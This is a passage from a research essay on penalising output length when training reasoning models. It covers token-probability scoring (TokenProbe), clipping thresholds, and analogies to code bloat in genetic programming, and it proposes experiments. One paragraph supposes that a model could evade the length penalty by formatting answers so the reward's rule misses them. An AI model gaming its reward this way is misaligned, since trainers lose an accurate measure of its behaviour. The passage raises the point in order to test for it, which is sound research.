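TokenProbe, Zeng and colleagues' method, measures how many standard deviations each token's log-probability lies above or below the response's average, and it needs neither a recognisable answer nor a classifier. In the trace where the team tracked the word "Wait", two early uses scored +0.47 and +0.22 and corrected mistakes, while two later uses scored −3.87 and −4.13 and led to wasted text.

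One trace is weak evidence, but Zeng and colleagues also compared many responses from two Qwen models. The quarter of responses with the largest share of above-average tokens was 31.4% more accurate than the quarter with the smallest share, and 57% shorter. Problem difficulty could explain much of this pattern, since an easy problem tends to get a short, confident and correct answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the improbable tokens in a hard solution were unnecessary.

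An improbable token may also mark the point where a model abandons a bad approach. DLER's higher clipping threshold keeps words such as "Wait" in the update for this reason, but TokenProbe can discourage them when their scores are low. In TokenProbe's tests, the smallest models lost accuracy on AIME 2025 while the larger ones had no net loss, so low probability may be a more reliable sign of waste in models that already reason well.

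### Predictions from genetic programming

**Growth may move to text that the penalty does not cover.** In the experiment by Soule and colleagues, deleting one kind of surplus code led to growth in another. A model trained with APR could similarly avoid the penalty without writing less, either by doing all its checking before it first states the answer or by stating the answer in a form that the rule doesn't recognise. The overall drop in length suggests that this did not happen on a large scale within 250 steps, but it could in a longer run.

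To test this, a trainer could train two copies of the same model for 1,000 steps, one with APR and the other with a penalty on total length. Plotting the number of tokens before and after the first answer would show whether the first part grows as the second shrinks. The measurement should locate the first answer by a different rule from the one used in the reward, because if the model has learned to give answers that the reward's rule misses, a measurement using that rule would miss them too. If total length rises again only under APR, the GP result carries over.

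The average harm from a penalty may come from a few failed runs. Soule and Foster found this in genetic programming populations, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes a language-model setting that collapsed from one initialisation but not from another. To test this explanation, a developer could repeat the same penalised run many times on a small model, changing only the random seed. If one run in ten fails, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. A cluster of good runs and a few very poor ones would support the explanation, while a similar small loss in every run would count against it. The result matters to developers because restarting helps with an unlucky run but not with a loss that occurs every time.

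A penalty and a cap may work better together than separately. Luke and Panait generally found this when they combined depth limits with other controls. The result may not always hold, since adding a length penalty to capped training caused a collapse in the BCR experiment, but that penalty also rewarded short wrong answers. A fairer test would train the same model with neither control, with a cap, with a penalty on correct answers only, and with both. It would need several strengths of each control to compare accuracy at the same average length, and several seeds to distinguish a real improvement from chance.
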